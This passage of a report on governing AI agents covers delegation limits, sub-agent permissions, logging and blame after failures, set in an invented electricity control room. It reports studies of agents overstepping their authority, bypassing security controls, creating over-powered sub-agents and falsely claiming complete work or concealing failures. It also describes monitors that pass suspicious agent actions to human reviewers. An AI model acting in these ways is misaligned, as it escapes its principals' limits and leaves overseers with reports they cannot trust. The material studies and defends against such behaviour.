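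*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) gives a similar example, in which an assistant preparing a report can process confidential records locally or send them to an outside service. Sending them discloses them to another company, and permission to read a document does not include permission to send it. The map therefore needs a row for every kind of step that affects someone outside the agent's workspace, such as contacting a generator.

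### What a delegation contains

A delegation sets out what the agent may do and who allowed it. For purchases of generation, it might look like this.

| Part | In the invented control room |
|---|---|
| Grantor | The shift supervisor |
| Permitted actions | Buy generation from listed suppliers to relieve a predicted overload |
| Limit | 9,000 euros a purchase and 18,000 euros a shift |
| Expiry | 22:00, when the supervisor's shift ends |
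| Withdrawal | The supervisor or the desk operator, at any time |
| Passing it on | The agent may give another agent only part of the authority it holds itself |

Whoever grants the agent an authority must hold it themselves. The supervisor can let the agent buy generation but cannot let it change the limit of line A, because the field engineer decides that. Because the grant expires, the next supervisor has to decide whether to renew it, so she does not inherit an agent she knows nothing about.

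Withdrawing an agent's authority is different from shutting it down. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026) points out that these powers can belong to different parties, as when a vendor runs an agent on a customer's behalf. If the supervisor withdraws the agent's authority to buy, it can still warn the operator about overloads, but if the vendor shuts it down, the operator loses those warnings too. The company therefore needs to know who holds each power and how to reach the vendor at any hour.

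Withdrawal also has to cover actions already under way. Zhou and Zhang describe messages that stay queued after their approval has ended and agents that keep working after the agent that instructed them has changed its plan. An agent that gets no confirmation may also repeat an operation that had already succeeded. In the control room, a lost confirmation could lead the agent to buy the same 60 MW twice.

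### An agent that may trade up to 50,000 dollars

Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, work through a delegation in detail. Alice, a fictional trader, owns a trading agent called AgentX. She allows it to trade up to 50,000 dollars between two set times, 30 days apart. Before each trade, software outside the agent checks four conditions:

1. Alice owns the agent.
2. She has granted it this permission.
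3. The time falls between the start and the end of the grant.
4. She has not revoked the grant.

If any condition fails, the trade does not go through.

On day 15, AgentX is responding more slowly than usual, which may mean that someone has tampered with its model. Alice revokes the grant while a 50,000-dollar trade is waiting. The trades run on a blockchain, a shared ledger that adds a block of records every 12 seconds. A revocation takes about 20 blocks, or four minutes, to become final, so any trade above 10,000 dollars has to wait for 64 blocks, or about 13 minutes. Alice revoked the grant five blocks after the trade joined the queue, so her revocation is final at block 25 and the software rejects the trade at block 64. If she had waited until block 50, the revocation would have become final at about block 70, probably too late to stop the trade.

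Organisations without a blockchain can use the same principle. The delay before a large action should be longer than the combined time it takes for someone to notice a problem and for a withdrawal to take effect.

The software in this example keeps no running total, so AgentX could make ten trades of $50,000 and pass the check each time. AgentX could also avoid the 13-minute delay by splitting a large trade into pieces of $10,000 or less.

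The published example involves only one agent. Suppose Alice sets a total limit of $50,000 for the whole period, and AgentX has used $15,000 by day 10. AgentX now tries to delegate parts of its task to sub-agents and makes four requests in turn.

| Grant that AgentX requests | Result |
|---|---|
| 20,000 dollars for currency trades until day 20 | Allowed, leaving AgentX with 15,000 |
| 10,000 dollars for currency trades until day 40 | Refused, because AgentX's own authority ends on day 30 |
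| 10,000 dollars to lend to other traders | Refused, because AgentX may trade but not lend |
| 20,000 dollars for a second sub-agent until day 20 | Refused, because only 15,000 is left |

The software has to deduct every grant from one shared total. If it only compared each request with Alice's original 50,000, it would approve the last request for 20,000, and AgentX could give 50,000 to each of ten sub-agents. The software also has to handle requests one at a time, because two sub-agents that checked the balance at the same moment could both spend the same money.

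When Alice revokes AgentX's authority on day 15, the sub-agent must lose its authority too, even though its own grant runs until day 20. Alice remains accountable for the sub-agent's trades, because adding a sub-agent does not add a person who could answer for them.

### Google DeepMind's framework

In February 2026, three Google DeepMind researchers proposed general rules for such chains. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, treat delegation as a transfer of authority, responsibility and accountability as well as of work. Their framework covers people who delegate to AI, AI systems that delegate to one another and AI systems that delegate to people. Several of its proposals bear on the authority map:

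- **Checkable tasks.** Whoever delegates a task should divide it until someone can verify the result of each part.
- **Permissions that match the risk.** An agent may hold standing permission for routine, reversible work. In critical infrastructure, it should get access only for the duration of a task, with human approval where appropriate.
- **Narrower authority at each step.** A sub-agent should receive only the access that its part of the task requires.
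- **Responsibility for subcontractors.** If agent A delegates to B and B delegates to C, B must check C's work and answer to A for it.
- **Liability firebreaks.** At set points in a long chain, an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down or stop and ask the person at the top for new authority.

A firebreak's first option, in which the agent accepts liability, is hard to reconcile with accountability as a relation in which someone faces consequences. An agent can accept liability only if a company or an insurer will pay on its behalf. The second option, stopping to ask a person, is easier to put into practice, and in a control room it is also safer as long as there is time for the person to answer.

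Tomašev and colleagues report no experiments. *AESP* (2026), which proposes a payment protocol for agents, describes their framework as conceptual and notes that it leaves implementation open.

The narrowing rule has the best support, which comes from a separate test. For *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) built software that gives each sub-agent a narrower permission and checks every action against it. They then simulated 2,000 cases in which an attacker had taken control of a sub-agent.

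| | Sub-agent inherits full access | Sub-agent receives narrowed access |
|---|---|---|
| Actions the attacker could take, out of 8,100 | 8,100 | 1.5 on average |

Each check took less than three millionths of a second, so speed is not a reason to leave it out. The result is good evidence that software can enforce the rule, though it follows almost directly from the design, and the researchers work for a company that sells a related product. The test does not show that people will choose sensible limits, and an attacker who controls an agent can still misuse whatever authority the agent has.

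Dantuluri and Sundi also found that LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, three widely used toolkits for building agents, do not restrict sub-agents in this way unless a developer adds the controls. A company that buys an agent should therefore ask how the agent limits its sub-agents. The firebreaks and the other market mechanisms in the DeepMind framework, such as reputation scores and competitive bidding between agents, are still proposals.

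### How agents fail the people who delegate to them

Mittal, Neville and colleagues (October 2026) collected 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents from January 2025 to June 2026 for *Babysitting AI Agents*. They developed a list of 23 kinds of failure and used a language model to find examples in the posts. The model identified 6,623 examples in 4,367 posts.

| Kind of failure | Share of reported failures |
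|---|---|
| Wasting time or resources, or stopping too early | 29.0% |
| Departing from instructions or an agreed plan, or planning badly | 26.8% |
| Giving a false account of its actions, tools or sources | 17.3% |
| Misjudging the limits of its authority | 15.7% |
| Flattery, overconfidence or giving in to the user | 6.8% |
| Exposing information | 2.5% |
| Passing a check without achieving its purpose | 1.9% |

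These are shares of complaints, so they do not measure how often agents fail. In a check against human labels, the classifier was right in about 95% of the cases it flagged, but it missed about a third of the failures that people found.

Of the 1,037 reports about authority, 498 concerned work outside the task and 276 concerned consequential steps that the agent took without asking. In 81, the agent asked when it should have gone ahead. In another 52, the agent left its assigned role. One user wanted only recommendations about a document, but the agent started rewriting it. In 42 reports, the agent created unnecessary sub-agents or gave them too much power.

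Mittal and colleagues then showed descriptions of these failures to 73 experienced users, with 14 to 17 people rating each kind. The failures users considered most serious were generally those they expected to be hardest to notice, including bypassing security controls, acting without permission and giving sub-agents too much power. An excessive permission may stay hidden until someone misuses it, unlike flattery, which is easy to see in a reply.

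The survey also suggests that incident reports will miss many failures. Thirteen of 16 users had experienced an agent flattering them or apologising too much, but none of the 73 mentioned it when asked to recall a failure. A company would learn more by asking staff about specific kinds of failure than by asking whether anything had gone wrong. But most of the Reddit communities focused on coding or on building and running AI, and the survey recruited frequent users, so staff in a control room might see a different mix of failures.

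Agents may overstep partly because they ask permission less readily when they are doing the work. In *DelegationBench*, Pochampally (2026) gave ten models short scenarios, such as whether to delete a file permanently when the user had only asked for a tidy folder. The models judged a proposed action in one test and carried out the task with simulated tools in another. Every model stopped to ask less often when it was acting, and for one the rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. An agent that answers sensibly when asked about its limits may therefore still ignore them when carrying out a task.

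Explicit written rules may help. In the same study, three of the models made the correct decision at least 97% of the time when they received such rules. "Ask before any purchase above 5,000 euros" is therefore a better instruction than "use your judgement about large purchases". Most of these cases were synthetic, so software outside the model should still block any purchase above the limit.

### Whose instructions the model follows

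AI companies also train their models to give some people's instructions more weight than others'. OpenAI describes the intended ranking in its Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave. In the December 2025 version, OpenAI's rules come first, followed by instructions from the developer who builds a product and then those from the user. Text the model finds on a web page or receives from a tool has no authority by default. If two instructions at the same level conflict, the later one generally replaces the earlier one.

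Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Claude takes instructions from Anthropic, "operators" and users. Operators here are the businesses that build products with Claude, so the desk operator in a control room is a user. Claude should trust the three roughly in that order, but operators cannot turn Claude against the users it is serving. Both documents describe the developers' aims and do not guarantee how a model will behave.

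Neither ranking matches the hierarchy of an electricity company. Suppose the IT department writes the agent's standing instructions, and everyone in the control room types requests to the agent. The IT department, which has no authority over the grid, then ranks above the head of operations, who is a user like the shift supervisor and a trainee.

The mismatch matters most when managers disagree. At 14:05 the head of operations tells the agent not to buy any more generation today. At 14:08 the head of safety tells it to restore the safety margin on line A by any available means. If the agent follows the later instruction, it buys the 60 MW, but it would not have bought it if the managers had written in the reverse order. The company may have a rule that safety takes precedence over cost, but the agent cannot apply that rule unless someone has told the agent about it.

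The company should therefore put the relevant parts of its authority map and precedence rules into the agent's standing instructions. Anthropic's constitution allows operators to tell Claude that one user has authority over some matters and another user over others. If a dispute arises that nobody foresaw, the instructions should tell the agent to stop, name both managers and ask the person who can settle it.

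These limits work only if the agent can tell who is giving the instruction. Zhou and Zhang distinguish information that may inform a decision from information that grants authority. A staff directory can tell the agent who the supervisor is, but an email containing the words "the supervisor has approved this" is only a claim. The approval has to come from the supervisor's own login.

### Agents that leave things out

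Even an agent that stays within its limits can give a misleading account of its work. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours of GPT-5.6 in coding work, and that Anthropic acknowledges its Opus 5 model can pass on sub-agents' claims without verifying them. It also describes an experiment by Guo and colleagues (2026), who gave agents broken tools, missing files or decoy sources and found that the agents would conceal the problem and report success.

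In the control room, an omission like this could be fatal. If the agent recommended switching without disclosing that it could not open the crew schedule, the operator would assume it had checked for a crew.

Smyth and colleagues measured how common incomplete reporting is when agents review sets of files, for example in a security audit. They tested agents running on 12 models and compared each final report with a log of the files the agent had opened. They did not obstruct the agents, and all the files were available and small enough for the models to handle.

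| Outcome | Runs | Share of 1,140 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Opened every file | 366 | 32.1% |
| Missed files and admitted it | 152 | 13.3% |
| Missed files and did not mention it | 213 | 18.7% |
| Missed files but claimed a complete review | 409 | 35.9% |

The test was lenient, because reading a single distinctive line counted as opening a file. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that opened everything. Requiring the agents to use sub-agents made the reviews more complete, but most of the reviews that still had gaps were misleading. An AI model classified the reports, and reviewing files is only one kind of task, so the rates may not apply elsewhere, but they are still too high to accept an agent's own summary as proof of what it did.

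A delegation should require the agent to list what it tried and failed to do. The company should also use separate software to list the sources the agent opened and the steps that failed, and show this list next to the agent's advice. The operator would then see "crew schedule: could not open" even if the agent left it out.

### Rule debt

*Redrawing the AI Map* describes a problem that develops more slowly. Organisations usually keep their decision rules in systems built for the purpose, such as approval workflows and permission settings. But anyone who writes an agent's instructions can create a rule in a sentence. A night supervisor in the control room might add "treat overloads below 105% as routine and do not call me". The agent would then apply this as company policy, although the rule has no official owner or version history, and nobody has tested it or compared it with the formal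 rules.

The paper calls this growing burden "rule debt". As with financial debt, the benefit comes first. The organisation later has to find all these rules, test them and reconcile them with its official policy. Until then, it remains responsible for decisions made under rules it may not know it has. If another shift sets the figure at 103%, or the field engineer lowers the limit of line A, the agent's behaviour may change in ways that nobody intended.

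The paper's argument is theoretical, and it does not measure how much rule debt organisations have. But the survey by Mittal and colleagues suggests how rule debt could grow. Among users who had experienced a failure, the most common long-term remedy was to change the agent's instructions (36% of the remedies they described). If every failure adds another sentence to a prompt, rules will accumulate fastest for the tasks the agent fails at most often.

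Instructions about tone or layout can stay informal. A rule that changes what the agent may do, or when it must call a person, should have a named owner and an expiry date, like any other delegation. The night supervisor's sentence would expire unless someone with the authority to set that threshold renewed it.

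## Keeping records and settling who answers after a failure

A supervisor's one-sentence rule can change what an agent does, but investigators can discover this only if the company stored the instructions in force that day. They also need a record of the model, its data and what the operator saw on screen. A decision record keeps all of these together so that people who were not present can work out what happened and who should answer for it.

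### The decision record

Suppose the operator receives the message about line A at 14:10 and decides to wait. Line B fails at 14:17. Line A now carries 530 MW, which her screen shows as 106% of its limit. According to the message, the line can run at up to 110% for 20 minutes, so she starts switching, which takes five minutes. At 14:21, before she has finished, protective equipment disconnects line A and part of the city loses power.

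| Field | Entry | What an investigator could not answer without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Warning model 4.2, with the standing instructions of 12 November | Did someone change the AI before the blackout? |
| Inputs | Flows at 14:09. Limit of line A 500 MW, checked on 2 November. Crew schedule from 13:30 | Did the fault lie in the model or in its data? |
| Advice as displayed | Image of the full message, which allowed waiting until 14:20 if the substation was clear | Did the screen present waiting as safe? |
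| What else she could see | Measured flows on both lines, but not the maintenance log | Could she have spotted the error herself? |
| Time available | Ten minutes, of which a call to the field engineer took two | Did she have a real chance to check? |
| Decision | Wait until 14:20. Desk operator, own login, 14:14 | Did anyone decide, and who? |
| Reason | "Substation clear until 15:00. Flow on A has fallen since 14:00" | Was waiting a judgement or an oversight? |
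| Outcome | Line B failed at 14:17, line A disconnected at 14:21, power back at 15:05 | How often does waiting end badly? |

The investigators compare the limit in the record with the maintenance log. On 20 November the field engineer had lowered the limit to 470 MW because of a damaged joint, but nobody entered the change in the AI system. Line A was therefore carrying 113% of its real limit. With the right figure, the AI would have predicted 111% instead of 104% and would not have offered waiting as an option. Without the inputs field, the investigators would know only that an operator waited and a line then failed.

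Software can fill in almost all of the record except the operator's reason. She should enter that before she knows the outcome, because if a blackout follows, it will affect how everyone remembers why she waited. The field for what other information she could see is easy to forget, but it matters because the missing fact often exists elsewhere in the organisation, as the analyst's note about Minab did.

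The company should also store any summary that someone else relied on. If the supervisor had approved a purchase after a phone call, the AI's original message would not show whether he had heard the conditions and doubts it contained.

In its *Response to Consultation*, submitted to the Financial Stability Board, the Spanish outsourcing association AEPROSER distinguishes explaining a decision from reconstructing it. Explaining it means describing how the model behaves, while reconstructing it means tracing the links between the data, the model, the decision, the human oversight and the person accountable. AEPROSER argues that a bank may be unable to reconstruct a decision even when its model works well. This is one respondent's view, not the Board's, but the invented blackout illustrates it, because even a perfect explanation of how the model calculated 104% would not reveal that the limit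 was out of date.

### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

For high-risk systems, the EU AI Act will make part of such a record compulsory, from December 2027 for uses like the control room. The European Commission's *Article 12* page sets out what the systems must be able to do. They must record events automatically throughout their lifetime, and the logs must serve three purposes:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification
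- helping the provider to monitor the system after selling it
- helping the deployer to monitor it in use.

According to Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging*, the Act prescribes no log format and, for most systems, no particular fields. The exception is remote biometric identification, where logs must include the start and end of each use, the database the system searched, the input that led to a match and the identity of the people who verified the result.

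Providers must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, according to Article 19 on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Article 26 gives deployers the same duty. Other laws, especially data protection law, can change the period for both. Banks keep the logs with the documents that financial regulation already requires.

According to the European Commission, Article 26 also requires a deployer that identifies a serious incident to immediately inform the provider first, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. So if the blackout counts as a serious incident, the supplier will hear about it before the regulator. The supplier may later dispute who caused it, so the company should secure its own copy of the evidence straight away.

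A log could comply with Article 12 without recording why the operator waited or what else she could see. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, identifies a similar gap in the evidence for human oversight. Companies tend to offer an organisation chart, but IAPP would rather see the named reviewer and their authority, the trigger for intervening, the escalation route and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally. An authority map and escalation rules supply most of this, and decision records the rest.

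Help Net Security also notes that a regulator may ask the company six months later to prove that nobody altered the log. One common method is to give each entry a digital fingerprint calculated from its content and the previous entry's fingerprint. Anyone who edits an old entry then has to recalculate every later fingerprint to hide the change. If an outsider such as an auditor has a copy of the latest original fingerprint, it won't match the recalculated one, which will reveal the edit.

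### When the supplier holds the evidence

The organisation that has to explain a decision often lacks the evidence to do so. *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (Jankov and Piernot, 2026) describes how an AI-assisted decision can pass through models, data sources, business rules and people at several companies. Business software often logs an AI service's inputs and outputs, but it often omits the model version, the prompt, the documents the system retrieved, the configuration, the thresholds and any later processing. Suppliers also update their models, so a system that a company tested in the spring may behave differently by the autumn.

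The AI Act's retention duties cover only logs under an organisation's control, so a company whose supplier stores everything could comply while keeping very little. How much evidence the company will have therefore depends on its contract with the supplier.

| What the company may lack | What the contract can require |
|---|---|
| The version that produced the advice | A version number with every output, and notice before each change |
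| The prompt, retrieved documents and configuration | Storage with each output, in a form the company can export |
| Thresholds and later processing | A dated list of changes, with the name of whoever approved each one |
| Records at the supplier's own suppliers | The same duties for those companies |
| Access after a failure | An immediate stop to deletion, and delivery within a fixed number of days |

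A regional electricity company may be too small to get all of this from a large AI provider. It can still save the exact text it sends and receives, and use a fixed model version if the provider offers one. Saving the original output matters because a language model may answer the same question differently when the company runs it again after a failure.

### The moral crumple zone

When evidence is missing, blame tends to fall on whoever was closest. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares that person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a highly automated system, the nearest operator can take the moral and legal blame for something she barely controlled, which protects the technology instead of a person.

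One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A blockage stopped the flow of cooling water, and a relief valve then stuck open and let more water escape. The control room had no direct reading of the water level, so the operators had to infer it from another tank. Because that tank stayed full, they concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the reactor's core melted.

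Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline. The presidential commission described systemic problems and recommended better design of the equipment that operators use, but it also wrote that the accident would have been minor without human failures. Elish notes that the managers had known for weeks about trouble with the clogged pipe and chosen to keep the reactor running.

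The idea faces three main objections. First, operators sometimes make serious mistakes. Elish accepts that the operators at Three Mile Island made the accident worse, and that the pilots in another of her cases had enough information to react. Her concept describes people who receive more than their fair share of blame, but it provides no way to calculate a fair share.

Second, operators do not always get the blame. Elish's counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in at least six accidents in the 1980s. The cause was a software error, and the press blamed the computer. The accidents became public almost two years after the first overdose, when inquiries had already found the manufacturer at fault. Elish therefore expects crumple zones mainly immediately after well-publicised accidents, before anyone has examined the evidence. This is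 a reason to have the evidence ready early.

The third objection is that Elish examines only a few famous accidents and how the public perceived them, particularly in the United States. She does not aim to analyse legal liability, and her cases cannot show how often operators take the blame unfairly.

### Experiments on AI-induced human responsibility

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 1,801 online participants in total, that tested whether people shift blame towards a human when the other party is an AI. Each participant read about a bank employee who processed loan applications with a partner, randomly assigned to be either an AI system or a human colleague. An internal investigation then found that the team had made a mistake, but did not indicate which member had caused it.

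Participants rated how responsible the employee was on a slider from 0 to 100. In some versions they judged someone else, and in others they imagined being the employee. The last column gives the effect size in standard deviations, which measure how widely the ratings varied.

| Experiment and mistake | Person judged | With an AI partner | With a human partner | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
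| 1. Discrimination | Self | 48 | 41 | 0.24 |
| 2. Falsified customer finances | Other | 65 | 51 | 0.71 |
| 2. Wrong file numbers | Other | 65 | 54 | 0.60 |
| 3. Loans too large to repay | Self | 59 | 48 | 0.52 |
| 4. Discrimination | Other | 64 | 55 | 0.40 |
| 4. Discrimination | Self | 56 | 45 | 0.46 |

The employee received more responsibility in every comparison when the partner was an AI. The effects ranged from small to fairly large by the usual conventions. The harm done made little difference in the second experiment, which compared falsified finances with a filing error.

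Nyilasy and colleagues think the cause is perceived autonomy. People see an AI as confined to the role its makers and managers gave it, so the human appears to be the one who could have acted differently. Participants in the second experiment rated the AI as much less autonomous than the human. In the statistical analysis, perceived autonomy accounted for 5.3 points of an average difference of 12.2, or about 44%, so other causes probably contribute. Participants also rated autonomy after they assigned responsibility, so some may have been justifying an answer they had already given. The later experiments found no evidence for two other explanations, that AI threatens people's self-worth or that people think it has less of a mind.

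In the first experiment, participants assigned themselves 41 points of responsibility when their partner was human and 48, slightly under half, when it was an AI. The results therefore do not mean that people readily accept blame.

The experiments all used imagined bank scenarios, the researchers did not preregister their plans, and stated opinions may not predict how a manager would treat a real employee. A more important limit for designers is that participants could divide responsibility only between the employee and the partner, not the bank that created the team or the AI's supplier. Refusing to blame the software is reasonable, since it cannot be accountable, but the employee may then take blame that belongs to other people in the chain.

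### How mock jurors judge professionals

Professionals who use AI may also face a jury. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a randomised study by Michael Bernstein and colleagues. More than 1,300 people read hypothetical lawsuits against a radiologist who had missed an abnormality, such as bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. They considered the radiologist more culpable if an AI had found the abnormality.

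Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that, in the team's earlier work, mock jurors were less likely to find a radiologist liable if the radiologist had agreed with the AI than if they had disagreed. Telling jurors the AI's error rates also reduced perceived liability.

The team then tested whether the radiologist's way of working affected how people judged a mistake. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 people read about a radiologist who reached the same wrong conclusion after reviewing a scan either once or twice. Nearly 75% found a failure in the duty of care after one review, compared with 53% after two.

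These findings give professionals a selfish reason to follow AI advice. If they reject it and it turns out to be right, a jury will probably judge them more harshly than if both they and the AI had been wrong. Any paperwork their employer requires for an override adds to this pressure. A decision record can counter some of the pressure by including the AI's known error rates and what the person checked independently.

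Real juries deliberate after hearing both sides argue, which may weaken or strengthen these effects. All of the cases also involved a missed abnormality, so they don't show how jurors would judge a doctor who followed a false alarm and gave a patient harmful treatment.

### Five ways to allocate answerability

An organisation has to decide in advance who will answer for failures. It could choose the last person to approve or act, a named senior manager, the organisation that deploys the system, the supplier, or several parties in proportion to their control. The loss of Air France flight 447 is a useful test of these options because several parties contributed to it, and two French courts reached opposite conclusions about the companies involved. The aircraft used conventional automation, but the same question arises with AI.

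On 1 June 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, and the autopilot disconnected. One pilot raised the nose until the wings lost lift, a condition called a stall. The crew never recovered from the stall. The aircraft hit the Atlantic about four and a half minutes after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board.

The design of the cockpit made recovery harder. Elish describes two pilots moving their controls in opposite directions, each unaware of what the other was doing. When the nose was extremely high, the computer rejected its own readings and the stall warning stopped. Lowering the nose, which was the right response, brought the warning back. Airbus already knew that ice could block the sensors and was starting to replace them, but this aircraft still had the old ones.

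Investigators of the 2009 Rio-Paris crash found in 2012 that the crew had mishandled the sensor problem and stalled the aircraft, according to The Nightly's *Court hears verdict in Air France and Airbus appeal case*. A court acquitted Air France and Airbus of manslaughter in 2023. It found errors of "imprudence" but no indisputable causal link to the accident, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026).

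The Paris Court of Appeal reversed this in May 2026. The Standard's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* (2026) reports that the court held the companies "solely and entirely responsible", and Airbus said it would appeal. According to Dawn's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 crash*, the court found that Airbus had underestimated the sensor problem and failed to inform crews properly, and that Air France had not trained or informed its pilots adequately. The court did not rule out pilot errors, but considered the crew insufficiently prepared for such a complex failure.

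| Who answers | On flight 447 | Main weakness in this case |
|---|---|---|
| The last person to approve or act | The pilots | They could not change the sensors or their own training |
| A named senior manager | For example, the airline's head of pilot training | The manager may have lacked the budget, or left years before the verdict |
| The deploying organisation | Air France | It did not design the sensors or the controls |
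| The supplier | Airbus | It did not employ or roster the crew |
| Several parties, in proportion to control | Airbus, Air France and perhaps the pilots | Someone has to measure control |

Making the last person answer for a failure makes responsibility clear. US aviation rules have long made the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft, and Elish notes that courts have consistently upheld this. But on flight 447, the pilots who would have had to answer died in the crash. The rule is fair only when the person had the time, information and training to do better.

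A named manager had years to improve the training that the pilots had only minutes to use. This fits Thompson's proposal to name, in advance, the people who must look for defects and repair them. But if the board refused the manager's request for money for simulator sessions, naming the manager would only shift the crumple zone from the pilots to the manager.

Companies last longer than managers and can compensate victims. But they are harder to convict, because prosecutors had to prove both that the companies were negligent and that their negligence caused the crash. The penalty may deter little, since the maximum fine of 225,000 euros was only a few minutes of either company's revenue. The case for holding the supplier accountable too is that it can collect reports of the same fault from all its customers, while one airline may see only a few.

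Proportional shares seem the fairest, but they require someone to weigh a pilot's four minutes at the controls against a manufacturer's years of warnings, and there is no accepted formula for this. The appeal court fined both companies the same amount, the legal maximum, so the fines don't show how much control each had relative to the other.

A workable arrangement would use different models of accountability for different purposes. People who are harmed should be able to turn first to the organisation that deployed the system, because they can identify it and it chose the system. The organisation can then recover part of the cost from the supplier if the contract and records support this. Within the organisation, named people should answer for the decisions they controlled.

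After the hypothetical blackout, customers would claim against the electricity company. The field engineer would have to explain whether he passed on the new limit, and the support engineer would have to explain why it never reached the AI. A senior manager would answer for the lack of an automatic comparison between the maintenance log and the AI's data. The operator would answer for waiting, though that looks reasonable given the information she had. The supplier would owe a share only if its software should have detected the outdated limit.

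### Records for learning and records for punishment

A record that clears one operator could be used against another, and operators will know this when they write down their reasons. If managers use records mainly to discipline people, staff will write "followed procedure" and leave out their doubts. The company then loses the information it most needs to prevent another failure.

Nyilasy and colleagues recommend safe channels for reporting near misses. They also suggest treating responsibility as shared and using it to diagnose failures, not only to punish people. They did not test these measures, but their experiments give a reason to try them, because staff who work with AI may already take on more responsibility than the facts justify.

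A system without any punishment would also be unfair. Relatives of the people who died on flight 447 said that a conviction would formally recognise their plight, even though the fines were tiny. If nobody outside the company could use its records, managers could use a promise of confidentiality to hide their own neglect.

The company can separate the two uses to some extent. The decision record should be available to any body with a legal right to demand an account. Near-miss reports should go to a safety team outside the operator's line of management, and the company should promise in writing not to discipline anyone for an honest mistake they report. The promise should not cover falsifying a record or deliberately bypassing a safety stop. The company must tell staff that a court may still order it to hand over the reports.

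Deletion dates should allow for how long both processes can take. Searchers took two years to recover the recorders from flight 447. By then, a company that kept its logs only for the AI Act's six-month minimum would have had no logs left to compare with them.

Learning from a failure can take less time than deciding whom to punish. The crash investigators reported in 2012, and the courts were still dealing with the case 14 years later. The electricity company can correct the limit of line A on the evening of the blackout, and check every other limit against the maintenance log that week, without waiting to settle who was at fault.

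## Testing the arrangement before and during use

The electricity company could have found line A's outdated limit before the blackout, but probably not by testing the AI's accuracy, because the AI calculated correctly from the figure it had.

### Why an accurate model is not enough

A test of the translation layer has to establish whether the right person received the advice in time, judged it well and acted on that judgement, which cannot be learned by comparing the AI's output with the right answers. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) cites the ChatBench study, in which an AI's accuracy alone did not predict the accuracy of people working with it. It also cites a review of many experiments, which found that people with AI did better on average than people without it, but often worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever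 was better. Even when advice does reduce errors, as in the AI Consult trial, the benefit to the people affected may be too small to detect.

### Five steps

A company can test the whole arrangement in five steps, starting with the cheapest and safest.

| Step | In the invented control room | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Paper walk-through | Staff talk through the warning about line A, using the authority map and a printed message | Whether they would do the same under time pressure |
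| Simulation with planted errors | Operators work a simulated shift in which some advice rests on an outdated limit or crew schedule | Whether they are as alert when errors are rare |
| Silent running | The AI analyses live data, but operators do not see its advice | How operators would respond to the advice |
| Limited use | One desk uses the AI on day shifts, and a second engineer checks each switching decision | How the arrangement copes at night or in a storm |
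| Continuous monitoring | The company keeps planting errors in simulations and rechecks a sample of real decisions | Failures that neither the planted errors nor the sample happens to include |

A **paper walk-through** can expose gaps before anyone has built much. In *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control*, Kent, De Ath and colleagues (2026) held preliminary walk-throughs of an AI agent called Mallard with UK controllers. These and some simple simulations suggested that its behaviour matched expert reasoning, but a full assessment is still to come.

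**Simulation with planted errors.** *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways of checking the human oversight that the EU AI Act requires. An auditor with a checklist can confirm that a stop button exists and that staff have had training. This is cheap, but a company could tick every box even if its staff never caught an error. An experiment instead has staff oversee the system for a set time and measures whether they notice wrong outputs and intervene correctly. This takes money and expertise, and the result may not apply to another workplace. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, for example by running an experiment when the checklist gives no clear answer. For a control room, where a missed error can kill someone, the experiment seems worth doing even when the checklist gives a clear answer.

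Some of the planted errors should affect the arrangement and not the model. The supervisor might not answer his phone, for example, or a message might reach the wrong desk.

During silent running, the AI runs on real data, including the gaps and delays that a simulation may leave out. When the AI would have switched but the operator waited, the disagreement does not show who was right, so experts have to review a sample of such cases.

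Limits on a system's early use should reduce the harm a mistake can do as well as the number of people using the system. According to TechSpot's *Air traffic control assisted by AI could arrive*, US aviation officials planned to launch a new AI-based tool in Washington, DC, one of the country's busiest air corridors. An electricity company with a choice would do better to start on a quiet part of its network.

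**Continuous monitoring.** Testing an AI agent before launch can never be complete. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that developers build agents to be flexible, so nobody can list every sequence of actions in advance.

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes two measures for companies where AI monitors pass suspicious actions to human reviewers. One is the share of planted flaws that get past both the monitors and the reviewers. The other is the time from an agent's action to the repair, divided into the waits for a flag, a review and a fix. A sudden rise in flags could create a backlog for the reviewers without slowing the monitors. The proposal notes that nobody has yet published a comparable test of the human reviewers. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) suggests also recording the defects that people find after a review, how severe they are and how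 long they took to find. A control room could use all these measures.

### Project Bluebird

Project Bluebird evaluates AI agents using the assessment that human trainees take. It is a partnership between NATS, the UK's main air traffic provider, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute.

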